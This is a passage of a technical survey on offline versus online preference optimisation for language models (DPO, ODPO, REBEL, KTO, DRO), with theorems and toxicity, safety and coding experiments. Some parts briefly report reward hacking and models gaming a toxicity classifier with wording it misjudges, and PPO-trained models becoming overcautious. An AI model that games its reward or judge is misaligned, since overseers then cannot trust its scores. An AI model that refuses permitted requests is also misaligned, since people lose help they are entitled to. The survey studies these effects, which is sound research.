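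The earlier coding example shows how the failure works. The reference model passes 25% of the time, beta is 0.5, and the optimal policy passes 71% of the time. Now add a third kind of output, text that is not a program, with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰. Suppose training produces a policy that gives every program, passing or failing, 9.5% less probability than the optimal policy does. The implied reward is then 0.05 too low for every program. This small error cancels in the margin between passing and failing programs, which is still exactly 1, so even a soft-label loss is at its minimum. But the missing 9.5% has gone to text that is not a program, which raises the KL divergence from 0.47 to 4.5 and lowers the objective from 0.48 to −1.6. In Song and colleagues' version, the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero, so the divergence is infinite and the objective is minus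 infinity.

The example also shows why the KL term, which is an average over the policy's outputs, must be estimated from the policy's own samples. About one fresh sample in ten would be a non-program with a very large log-ratio, while samples from the reference model would almost never include one. Stored samples could be used to estimate the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), but that divergence would rise only from 0.45 to 0.55.

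The DPO loss itself contains a term that helps keep the policy close to the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) isolates this term by expanding the loss around the reference model. One term of the expansion increases the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and another penalises the square of that margin. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. On stored pairs, this is true only near the start of training. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the squared term lowers the probability of both stored responses and raises that of responses outside the data. The paper's remedy is to give more weight to stored pairs that have become more likely under the current policy.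 This assumes that the reference model and the policy can produce the same responses, and it cannot supply a response that the dataset lacks.

Song and colleagues tested a more direct remedy that uses the stored pairs for the DPO loss and fresh, unlabelled samples to estimate the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. So fresh samples can help even when nobody scores them. The win rate was still below that reported for PPO in earlier work, which suggests that better control of the KL term explains only part of PPO's advantage.

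Their comparison also assumes, for RLHF but not for DPO, that the reward model's outputs stay within a fixed range. They concede that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the learned reward were unbounded, but defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise learned rewards. With unit tests, the assumption holds automatically because the reward is always between 0 and 1.

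### When both responses lose probability

A bad policy can minimise an offline loss, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training sometimes finds such a policy. They study likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss. To rule out complicated causes, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

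The displacement arises from how the network represents the two answers. The network scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. A DPO step moves the context vector towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the step may raise a third token's score more than either of theirs. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure how similar the network's internal representations of the two texts are, and the most similar pairs contribute most to the displacement. Displacement can undo safety training. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs largely prevented the fall.

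Putting the scores back into a pairwise loss would not solve this. The analysis covers a broad family of losses that depend on the difference between the two log-probabilities, including IPO and the score-regression method REBEL. It also covers pairs the model generated itself before training. The single-token experiments gave similar results with IPO. In code, the riskiest pairs are presumably a passing program and a failing one that differ by a few characters. Repeated sampling at least allows a correction. If a policy starts writing "Yes" when "No" is right, "Yes" appears in the fresh samples, the verifier marks it wrong, and the next update can lower its probability.

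Displacement can also be desirable. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose features are evenly spaced on a line. The best response is at one end and is missing from the data. The stored pair shows that the middle response beats the worst one, at the other end. If all three start with equal probability and the model can only shift probability along the line, a moderate update gives the best response 67%, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. Both stored responses have become less likely, and the model has correctly extrapolated to a response outside the data.

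### Checking can be easier than writing

In RLHF, a reward model trained on the same stored pairs as DPO labels the fresh samples, so it is unclear what sampling could add. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that it adds nothing under ideal conditions. RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, each training stage reaches its exact optimum, and that optimum is a policy the model can represent. This result does not depend on coverage. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' separation, which relies on two different sets of rewards because the reward model is bounded and DPO's implied reward is unbounded.

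Yet the gap appeared when Swamy and colleagues tried to meet these conditions. They trained summarisation models with DPO in both an offline and an online arm, using the same starting model and preference data. In the online arm, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on those preferences, and paired the best with the worst. The online version won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, even when they used less preference data. Both arms used the same form of regularisation, which is evidence that control of the KL term doesn't explain the whole gap.

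Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer takes a simpler function than producing one. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can be learned from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while DPO has to search all policies. If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, the online gain shrank to about 1 point. With a reward that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference, there was no gain. To learn that reward, a model would have to memorise the reference summaries, and it could then write them out.

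I find the word-overlap result more convincing, because a coverage explanation would also predict a smaller gap for two-word summaries. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored data cover them better.

### A verifier that needs no learning

Running unit tests on a new program provides information that no reward model trained on the stored pairs could supply, so the information puzzle doesn't arise. The developer also doesn't have to train a reward model, so the reward error in Song and colleagues' bound for RLHF is zero. Any remaining shortfall comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm failing to find the optimum. The equivalence theorem extends to a reward model trained on pass-or-fail labels, but it does not cover reinforcement learning that runs the tests directly.

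But an offline developer can run the same tests by sampling from the reference model as often as they like, then scoring and storing every program. Online training's remaining advantage is that it scores programs the reference model would rarely write, because they come from an improving policy.

The case for stored data starts from the formula for the optimal policy, in logarithms:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

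This equation holds for each response separately, regardless of which model wrote it, so a developer can replace π* with the policy being trained, square the difference between the two sides, and minimise the average over stored data. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that this loss is zero only at the optimal policy, provided that the data include every possible response and the model can represent that policy. The responses can occur in any proportions and need no reweighting. When the data come from the reference model, the gradient differs from that of reinforcement learning by one factor per response, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If the network cannot represent π* exactly, the two methods may settle on different policies.

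The equation uses the score itself, so it fixes the level that pairs leave undetermined. In Xu and colleagues' example, a policy that satisfies it for y₁ and y₂ has no probability left for y₃. But if the policy satisfies the equation with even a small error, unseen responses can again receive probability. The policy that gave 9.5% to non-programs missed the equation by only 0.05 on each program, and Song and colleagues' counterexample essentially assumes that this regression has already succeeded to within a small error. Scores limit how much probability unseen responses can receive, but the loss still doesn't measure which of them receive it.

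Supervised fine-tuning can reach the same target. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) sample responses from the reference model, weight each one by e^(r/β)/Z(x), and fine-tune the policy on the weighted responses. They show that if the samples contain a share s of the optimal policy's probability, the best policy confined to those samples falls short of the optimum by β log(1/s). Further passes over the same samples cannot reduce this gap. With a pass-or-fail verifier and a pass rate of p, it takes about 1/p attempts on average to find one success. At a pass rate of one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

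Refreshing the samples makes successes more common. Suppose the pass rate starts at 2%, beta is 0.5, and each round's result becomes the reference model for the next. Every round multiplies the odds of passing by e², so the pass rate rises from 2% to 13%, then 53%, then 89%. A single round with beta at one sixth has the same target, because three factors of e² make e⁶. The formula can therefore already describe any policy that refreshing leads to. But the single round has to learn that policy from samples of which only 2% pass, while 53% of the samples pass in the last of the three refreshed rounds. If the pass rate is truly zero, neither approach can raise it.

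### How much coverage offline learning needs

Song and colleagues' requirement that the data cover every policy applies to DPO and IPO, not to offline learning in general. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) study stored responses with scalar rewards and prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds that require coverage of only the optimal policy. For a pass-or-fail verifier, the coverage coefficient C is always below 1/p, where p is the pass rate. It is 2.84 in the coding example and about 50 for a pass rate of 2% with beta at 0.1, both far below 10⁴⁷⁰. Their method is pessimistic: it lowers the estimated reward of responses with few observations before computing the policy. DPO has no such step, and its loss does not prevent unseen responses from gaining probability.

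The amount of data these bounds require also grows with the number of possible responses, because the analysis treats each response as unrelated to the others. Text has too many possible responses for this to be practical without generalisation. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows the stored responses to come from a policy other than the reference model, provided that policy covers the optimal policy's responses.

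Training on offline data is harder for agents that use tools. In plain text generation, adding a token to a text always has the same result, so a final reward between 0 and 1 can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β). Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that this kind of argument fails when the same action can have different results, as it may when a tool's output varies. Data from the reference model then cover the optimal policy in a weaker sense, and learning can take many more samples. Liu also shows that treating estimated rewards as accurate can fail badly when the KL penalty is weak and many actions are rare in the data, a failure that a pessimistic estimate avoids.

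The clearest recent theorem in favour of fresh samples is about preference pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO on stored pairs with DPO on pairs from the current policy, using noisy Bradley-Terry labels. In the online version, each batch improves the policy, and the better policy produces a more informative batch. Both methods need a minimum number of samples, about C, before they learn anything. To get within a distance ε of the optimal policy's parameters, any offline method needs on the order of C/ε² samples. The online method needs about C log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, where R limits how far the parameters can move. With C at 1,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, the offline method needs 100,000 samples and the online method roughly 4,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

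That advantage may not carry over to feedback from a verifier. In the same setting, where the log-probabilities are linear in known features, Kim and colleagues note that a developer who observes the rewards directly can recover the optimal policy exactly by regression, so repeated sampling is unnecessary. They also design a fixed set of comparisons. Mixing these in equal parts with the policy's own samples removes the dependence on C and takes only two rounds. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that combining stored preferences with online exploration can require fewer samples than using either alone.

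*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) assumes a verifier and a reference model that gives each correct solution some minimum probability. Sampling from that fixed model and keeping the solutions that pass is enough to learn, but the work of finding correct solutions is multiplied by the work of reaching the required accuracy. Choosing the training problems adaptively keeps the two from multiplying. Some of the benefit of online training may therefore come from updating the choice of problems, while the reference model still writes the answers.

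### From theorems to real models

Nobody can measure the coverage ratio C over all the texts a language model might write. The lower bounds describe the hardest problems in a class, and a given set of coding problems may be much easier. The upper bounds often treat responses as unrelated or assume a linear model, but a network that learns from one program also changes its probabilities for many similar ones. These changes can produce the harmful shift from "No" to "Yes" or the useful extrapolation to a better response, and C alone doesn't predict which will happen.

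The guarantees for online training are idealised too. They assume that reinforcement learning finds the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, but GRPO learns nothing from a problem if the responses within each group all get the same score. The argument for measuring the KL penalty on fresh samples does not apply to training without one, as in Li and colleagues' runs. The theorems also do not give a practical figure for how often to refresh a particular model's samples, which Lanchantin and colleagues varied in their experiments at Meta.

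## Experiments that put toxicity scores into pairwise losses

The theorems don't establish how much a developer loses in practice by reducing two scores to a winner and a loser. Toxicity is a good test case because the gaps between scores range from almost 0 to almost 1.

### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues keep DPO's pairs and its logistic loss but subtract an offset from the margin. Their method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), has the loss

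$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\log(r_w-r_l)$$

where m is the DPO margin, and r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The number α sets the strength of the offset. It is 1 in the main experiments, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary DPO. The loss also has an interpretation in terms of noise. Suppose we add independent random noise with a Gumbel distribution to the two rewards that the policy implies. The Bradley-Terry probability is then the chance that the preferred response still has the higher reward. ODPO replaces this with the chance that it is higher by more than Δ.

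The toxicity experiment used the set-up described earlier, with GPT-Neo 2.7B, 10,000 prompts and two sampled continuations of each. It compared DPO and ODPO training at six values of beta and three dataset sizes, measuring toxicity and KL divergence on 256 evaluation prompts. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO left toxicity close to its starting level, while ODPO cut it almost in half. The gap narrowed with 10,000 pairs. The Pareto front contains the results that no other result beats on both toxicity and divergence. ODPO produced all the points on it at the two smaller dataset sizes and 57% at the largest.

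ODPO also did better than DPO at steering GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews. With 7,500 pairs and beta at 0.5, ODPO reached an average reward of 0.87 at a divergence of 3.1, while DPO reached 0.83 at 4.1. With 10,000 pairs, the rewards rose by only 0.02 to 0.03, but the divergence jumped to 19 for ODPO and 32 for DPO.

These jumps make the comparison between dataset sizes hard to interpret. Going from 9,000 to 10,000 toxicity pairs increases the data by only a ninth, which seems too little to explain why DPO suddenly starts working. If the number of passes over the data is fixed, more pairs also mean more updates, so DPO may have needed longer training or a higher learning rate. The result at 8,000 pairs shows that ODPO made faster progress under one training recipe, but it doesn't show that DPO cannot learn from those pairs.

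### What the offset changes

With toxicity scores, ODPO requires a smaller margin than DPO on practically every pair, although Amini and colleagues describe its offset as a lead that the preferred response must have over the other. The offset is the logarithm of the gap between two probabilities. That gap is at most 1, so the offset is never positive. It is −0.22 for a gap of 0.8 and −3.00 for a gap of 0.05.

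With α at 1 and d for the score gap, the loss on one pair simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma(m-\log d)=\log\left(1+d\,e^{-m}\right)$$

At the start of training the margin is zero, so ODPO gives a pair with score gap d a gradient weight of d/(1 + d). That is 0.44 for a gap of 0.8 and 0.05 for a gap of 0.05, while DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5. ODPO therefore treats clear pairs much as DPO does, and its main effect is to give near-ties about a tenth of the weight they have under DPO.

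The sentiment scores run from 0 to 2, so some offsets there are positive. A negative review scores at most 0.5 and a positive one at least 1.5, so a pair with one of each has a gap between 1 and 2 and an offset between 0 and 0.69. Pairs of two positive or two negative reviews have a gap of at most 0.5 and again get a negative offset.

One ablation supports the view that the benefit comes from requiring a smaller margin on near-ties. With 5,000 sentiment pairs, the logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4. An offset equal to the raw score difference, which is positive even for near-ties, needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. If this view is right, a developer might get much of the benefit by dropping near-ties and running ordinary DPO. The ablations don't test this, because they vary the form and strength of the offset but not the choice of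 pairs.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) offers some indirect evidence that choosing pairs with a wide score gap can partly substitute for an offset. The paper is mainly about training against a model's internal activations, but its baseline is plain DPO on classifier scores. For each of 10,000 toxic comments, Wehner and Fritz sampled five replies from Gemma-3-1B and paired the least toxic with the most toxic, which widens the typical gap. Training on 70% of these pairs, about 7,000, cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%, whereas DPO barely worked for Amini and colleagues with 8,000 pairs. However, the two experiments used different models and prompts, and Wehner and Fritz's result comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, where sampling error alone on the 12-point drop is about 5 percentage points.

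ODPO does not fix two of DPO's problems. The loss log(1 + d·e^(−m)) keeps falling as the margin m grows, whatever the gap d, so the best margin is still infinite. The method also still needs two responses to every prompt, and it has to drop ties because the logarithm of a zero gap is undefined. With a pass-or-fail verifier, ODPO is the same as DPO, because every usable pair has a gap of 1 and the offset is therefore zero.

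### Regression on the score gap

A squared loss gives the margin a finite target. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proposes the following loss for a pair of stored responses:

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}\right)^2$$

The last term is the margin, so the loss is zero when the margin equals the score gap. With beta at 0.5, training should multiply the probability ratio between the two responses by e^1.6, or 4.95, for a gap of 0.8, and by 1.11 for a gap of 0.05. The loss can also use tied pairs, for which the ratio should stay unchanged. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that the minimiser is the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective if the pairs cover every possible response. The same condition makes guarantees for stored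 data hard to apply to real models.

REBEL (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same squared loss repeatedly. In each round, the current policy generates new pairs and replaces the reference model. The target is finite within a round, but successive rounds can keep moving the policy away from its starting point.

Neither method adds much for a pass-or-fail verifier. Every untied pair has a score gap of 1, so they all have the same target and the squared loss becomes IPO with a different beta. The only gain over IPO comes from using tied pairs. The regression should matter more for toxicity scores or the fraction of tests passed, where the gaps vary.

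The experiments on both methods mostly use learned reward models, but one isolates the effect of the loss unusually well. On a summarisation task, Gao and colleagues trained an iterative version of DPO that differs from REBEL only in the loss. Both sample pairs of summaries from the current policy and score them with the same reward model, but iterative DPO uses only which summary scored higher, while REBEL uses the difference between the scores. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one.

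| Model size | DPO, stored pairs | DPO, fresh pairs | REBEL, fresh pairs | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7 | 47.2 | 55.1 | 51.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 67.4 |

Replacing the winner's label with the score gap added 7 to 8 points, about as much as moving from stored to fresh pairs, which added 4.5 and 9.4. However, the move to fresh pairs also replaced human labels with a reward model's. REBEL, unlike iterative DPO, also has a finite target as well as using the size of the gap. Running IPO on the same fresh pairs would separate the effects of these two differences, because IPO has a finite target but ignores the size of the gap.

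Gao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, and trained the model on these stored pairs with either DPO or one round of REBEL. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, REBEL won 48.3% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 44.9% for DPO and 22.9% for the untrained model. Without the correction, REBEL and DPO were practically equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%. REBEL's gain over DPO is much smaller here than in the summarisation experiment. One possible reason is that the best and worst of five responses nearly always differ clearly in reward, so the exact size of the difference adds less information.

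The distillation experiments test whether scores can protect against misleading pairs. The researchers built sets of 30,000 summary pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, trained a reward model on each set, and regressed the policy on that model's scores. When the data had no length bias, the method did about as well as earlier pairwise methods. When the data was biased, it did better than DPO and IPO, especially with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model. Unit tests don't need this protection because they aren't fitted to preferences, but a toxicity classifier is a trained model with its own biases, so the extra penalty might still be useful there.

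REBEL's image experiment, where an aesthetic predictor rates each picture, is the closest either method comes to using a classifier score. REBEL reached about the same quality as PPO and converged faster. Matrenok and colleagues later used REBEL as a baseline for QRPO, which, unlike REBEL, doesn't need a second response.

### When both responses are unsafe

Regression restores the size of the gap between two scores but not their level. If two continuations have toxicities of 0.9 and 0.8, the squared loss sets a target margin of 0.1 and does nothing to make both less likely. Xu and colleagues tested what such pairs do to DPO, using SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 human comparisons in which each response is also labeled safe or unsafe. They marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They trained Llama-2-7B and graded it with the dataset's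 official evaluation models, which they kept out of training. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs where both are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
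| DPO on fresh pairs, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on fresh pairs, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the safety rate by 9 points and helpfulness by about 4, even though it left less training data. This is direct evidence that the responses' level of safety matters.

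Dropping the pairs in which both responses were safe left only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which are the pairs a pass-or-fail safety checker would produce. The model became much safer, but its helpfulness fell by more than 5 points because none of the remaining pairs compared responses on helpfulness. Training only on toxicity scores is likely to cause a similar problem.

For the runs on fresh pairs, Xu and colleagues sampled responses from the fine-tuned model, labelled them with a learned reward model, trained with DPO, and repeated the process from the resulting model. Two rounds raised the safety rate to 99.7%, so fresh samples closed the safety gap with PPO without any change to the pairwise loss. But after four rounds, helpfulness was still more than 7 points lower than in the PPO run with the same fine-tuning. With Llama 1, iterative DPO also matched PPO on safety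 (100% safe responses against 98.6%) but scored lower on helpfulness (−2.79 against +0.66). We can't tell from these runs whether PPO does better because it uses the size of the reward or because of other differences between the algorithms.

### Pairs built with thresholds

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) applied similar filters to classifier scores. They trained a prefix of 50 artificial tokens to steer an otherwise unchanged model. For each prompt, they sampled 25 responses from the original model and 25 from a version that others had already detoxified, then scored them all with Perspective API. The preferred response was the detoxified model's least toxic one, provided it scored below 0.5. The rejected response came from the original model and had to score at least 0.3 higher.

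The two thresholds address different losses of information. The margin of 0.3 removes near-ties, which ODPO would keep with a low weight. The ceiling of 0.5 removes pairs such as 0.95 and 0.6, where the gap is wide but the winner is still toxic. ODPO would give that pair a weight of 0.26, about half of DPO's. However, the ceiling also means that the developer learns nothing from a prompt if every response to it is toxic.

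The resulting models were far less toxic. The toxic rate below is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 25 samples was toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, so an increase suggests less fluent writing.

| Model | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after | Detoxified model's rate | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.7 → 10.9 |
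| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.0 → 14.4 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.1 → 12.6 |

On two of the three, the trained prefix made the model less toxic than the detoxified model that had supplied the preferred responses. This is plausible because those responses were the best of 25. Before DPO, Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the prefix to imitate the detoxified model. Without this step, DPO still lowered toxicity but perplexity rose sharply, which they compare to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task properly. Fine-tuning alone kept the text fluent but barely reduced toxicity. The imitation step also moves the policy closer to the responses in the pairs, much like the fine-tuning on safe responses that helped DPO in the SafeRLHF experiments.

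Such pairs can also be built without a classifier's scores. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had each model flag and rewrite its own toxic sentences, then ran DPO with the rewrite as the preferred response. They used Perspective only to grade the result. The share of toxic outputs fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the smaller model, they also compared their method with CMD, which uses Perspective's scores to build its training data. With the same 6,000 prompts, the toxic share fell from 26.8% to 11.4% with the model's own rewrites and to 14.4% with CMD. Using Perspective's scores to build the training data therefore gave no advantage here, though the two methods also rewrite text differently.

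### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

A fair comparison would train the same model once with DPO and once with an online method, using the same prompts and classifier, then report toxicity at equal divergence from the starting model. The ODPO experiment and the PPO run in *RL-IF* come close, but their training budgets and evaluations differ.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares DPO with PPO, but for harmlessness in general and with a learned reward model. The method trains models towards and away from helpfulness and harmlessness, then combines the changes in their weights. With PPO, the resulting models balanced the two qualities better but tended to be overcautious. PPO was also much less consistent. Across three random seeds, the weight changes for helpfulness had an average cosine similarity of 0.257 with PPO and 0.999 with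 DPO, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. According to the paper, the likely cause is PPO's sensitivity to noise in the reward. A fixed toxicity classifier always gives the same text the same score, but it can still be wrong, and PPO would then reinforce its errors.

Online methods make it easy to combine toxicity with other goals. *Text Detoxification* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to rewrite toxic sentences without changing their meaning. The reward is a weighted combination of a toxicity classifier's score and a measure of similarity to the original. A developer could rank stored responses by the same combined score and form pairs from them. This would avoid the one-sided training that made Xu and colleagues' model less helpful, although the pairs would still not record how far apart the two scores were.

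### The same classifier as teacher and judge

Amini and colleagues, Wehner and Fritz, and Arif and colleagues all grade their models with the classifier that labelled the training pairs. This is a reasonable way to compare how well different losses optimise a given score, as in the finding that ODPO outperforms DPO at 8,000 pairs. It is weaker evidence that readers would find the text less toxic, because a model can also lower its score by producing wording that the classifier misjudges. Online training has the same weakness, and the risk may be greater there because the policy can keep searching for such wording.

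Measures of text quality can catch some of these failures, but no single one is enough. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that a DPO-trained GPT-2 Large has a maximum toxicity of 0.180 on RealToxicityPrompts, against 0.385 for the original. Its perplexity also fell from 25.6 to 21.6, which alone would suggest an improvement, but a measure of word-pair variety fell from 0.87 to 0.76. The paper interprets the two drops together as a sign that the model had narrowed to a small set of safe continuations. Perplexity rose when Arif and colleagues used DPO alone, so a large change in either direction is a reason to read the outputs.

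Judges that were not used in training are a better check. Zhang and colleagues use Perspective only for grading, and Xu and colleagues also use separate models for evaluation. In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train GPT-Neo 2.7B, the base model in the ODPO experiment, with online PPO and score its outputs with four toxicity judges, one of which is the classifier that supplied the reward. Applying the same test to ODPO and DPO would show whether the offset makes text less toxic or only improves one classifier's score.

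The experiments are also limited by their choice of models. GPT-Neo 2.7B (2021) and GPT-2 Large (2019) had no safety training beforehand, and Wehner and Fritz chose a Gemma model without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave toxic replies. Most pairs sampled from a model like the instruction-tuned one would have two low toxicity scores and a small gap between them, so ODPO would give nearly all of them little weight, and a filter like Arif and colleagues' would discard them.

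## Offline losses that learn from one scored response at a time

To train on a single scored response, a developer needs to know how high the score must be before the response deserves a higher probability than the reference model gives it. For each prompt, this level is beta times the logarithm of the partition function Z(x). We can call it the break-even reward, V*(x), and the formula for the optimal policy becomes

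$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose a developer has stored one continuation with a toxicity of 0.9, with no other to compare it with. If its prompt is the one from the earlier example, with one mild continuation and two toxic ones, the break-even reward is 0.76 at a beta of 0.5. Because the reward is 1 minus toxicity, any continuation with a toxicity above 0.24 should become less likely. This one should fall to 27% of its original probability.

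The stored record doesn't include V*(x), which differs between prompts. It is 0.48 for the coding problem that the reference model solves 25% of the time and 0.95 for the one it solves 90% of the time. V*(x) can't be left out, because the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. With V*(x) set to zero on the harder problem, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by 7.39 and leaves failing programs unchanged, which gives a total of 2.60. Offline methods for single responses differ mainly in where they get V*(x).

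### One reference point for a whole batch

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes responses labelled good or bad and uses one reference point, z₀, in place of a separate break-even reward for each prompt. The name comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and weigh the two differently. Write m for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the log-ratio of a stored response. In the notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss on one response is

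$$\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(m-z_0))\big)\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-m))\big)\ \text{if bad}$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad responses, for example when only one program in fifty passes. The reference point is a rough estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and all responses in a training batch share it.

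In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) object that KTO in effect assumes the same partition function for every prompt in the batch. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of a passing program by 2.84 on one of the two coding problems and by 1.09 on the other, but KTO gives both programs' gradients the same weight if their log-ratios are equal.

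Like DPO, KTO has no finite target, since the loss on a good response keeps falling as m grows. But the weight on its gradient is largest at m = z₀ and shrinks in both directions, to 42% of the peak when β(m − z₀) is ±2 and 7% when it is ±4. A good response that has become very unlikely therefore has little influence. This helps if a toxicity classifier has mislabelled the response, but hurts if the response is a correct program that the policy is unlearning.

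Converting a continuous score to a binary label discards most of its information. With a threshold of 0.5, toxicity scores of 0.51 and 0.95 get the same label, while 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite ones. A pass-or-fail verifier's score is already a binary label, so nothing is lost at this step.

Evidence on KTO's performance is mixed. *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it matches or outperforms preference-based methods. Richemond and colleagues found it clearly weaker than their own method. Matrenok and colleagues left it out of their tests, partly because earlier work had found it weaker than DPO on similar benchmarks.

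### Learning the break-even reward

Richemond and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to predict the break-even reward from the prompt. The policy and this value network, V, share one squared loss on stored responses and their scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

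Richemond and colleagues prove that only the optimal policy and the true break-even reward together bring this loss to zero, provided that the stored data can contain every response the reference model can write. The proof relies on probabilities summing to one. If V is too low for a prompt, the loss could reach zero only if the response probabilities added up to more than one, which is impossible.

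With one stored response per prompt, however, this constraint barely restricts V. For a single passing program with beta at 0.5, the policy can fit the data exactly whether V is 0.9 or 0.2, by making the program 1.22 times as likely as under the reference model in the first case and 4.95 times as likely in the second. The value network can learn the right V only by generalising from other prompts, which here means predicting from a problem's text how often the reference model solves it. Errors in V matter more when beta is small. At a beta of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in V changes the target probability by a factor of 1.65.

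A value network matters much less in ordinary reinforcement learning. It reduces noise, but subtracting any per-prompt constant from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the responses come from the current policy. Richemond and colleagues show that this isn't true for stored responses, where a wrong constant biases the update. A single constant would work for all prompts only if they all had the same break-even reward.

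DRO did significantly better than KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers to general requests, with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. The DRO paper has no experiments with unit tests. Matrenok and colleagues argue that training two networks together, as DRO does, gives up the simplicity and stability that make offline methods attractive. They left DRO out of their own comparison, noting that it has no open implementation.

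DRO treats a response as one action with one score. If each reasoning step had its own reward, DRO would have to add the rewards up, which loses the information about which step was wrong. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to rewards for individual steps.

### Estimating it from several scored responses

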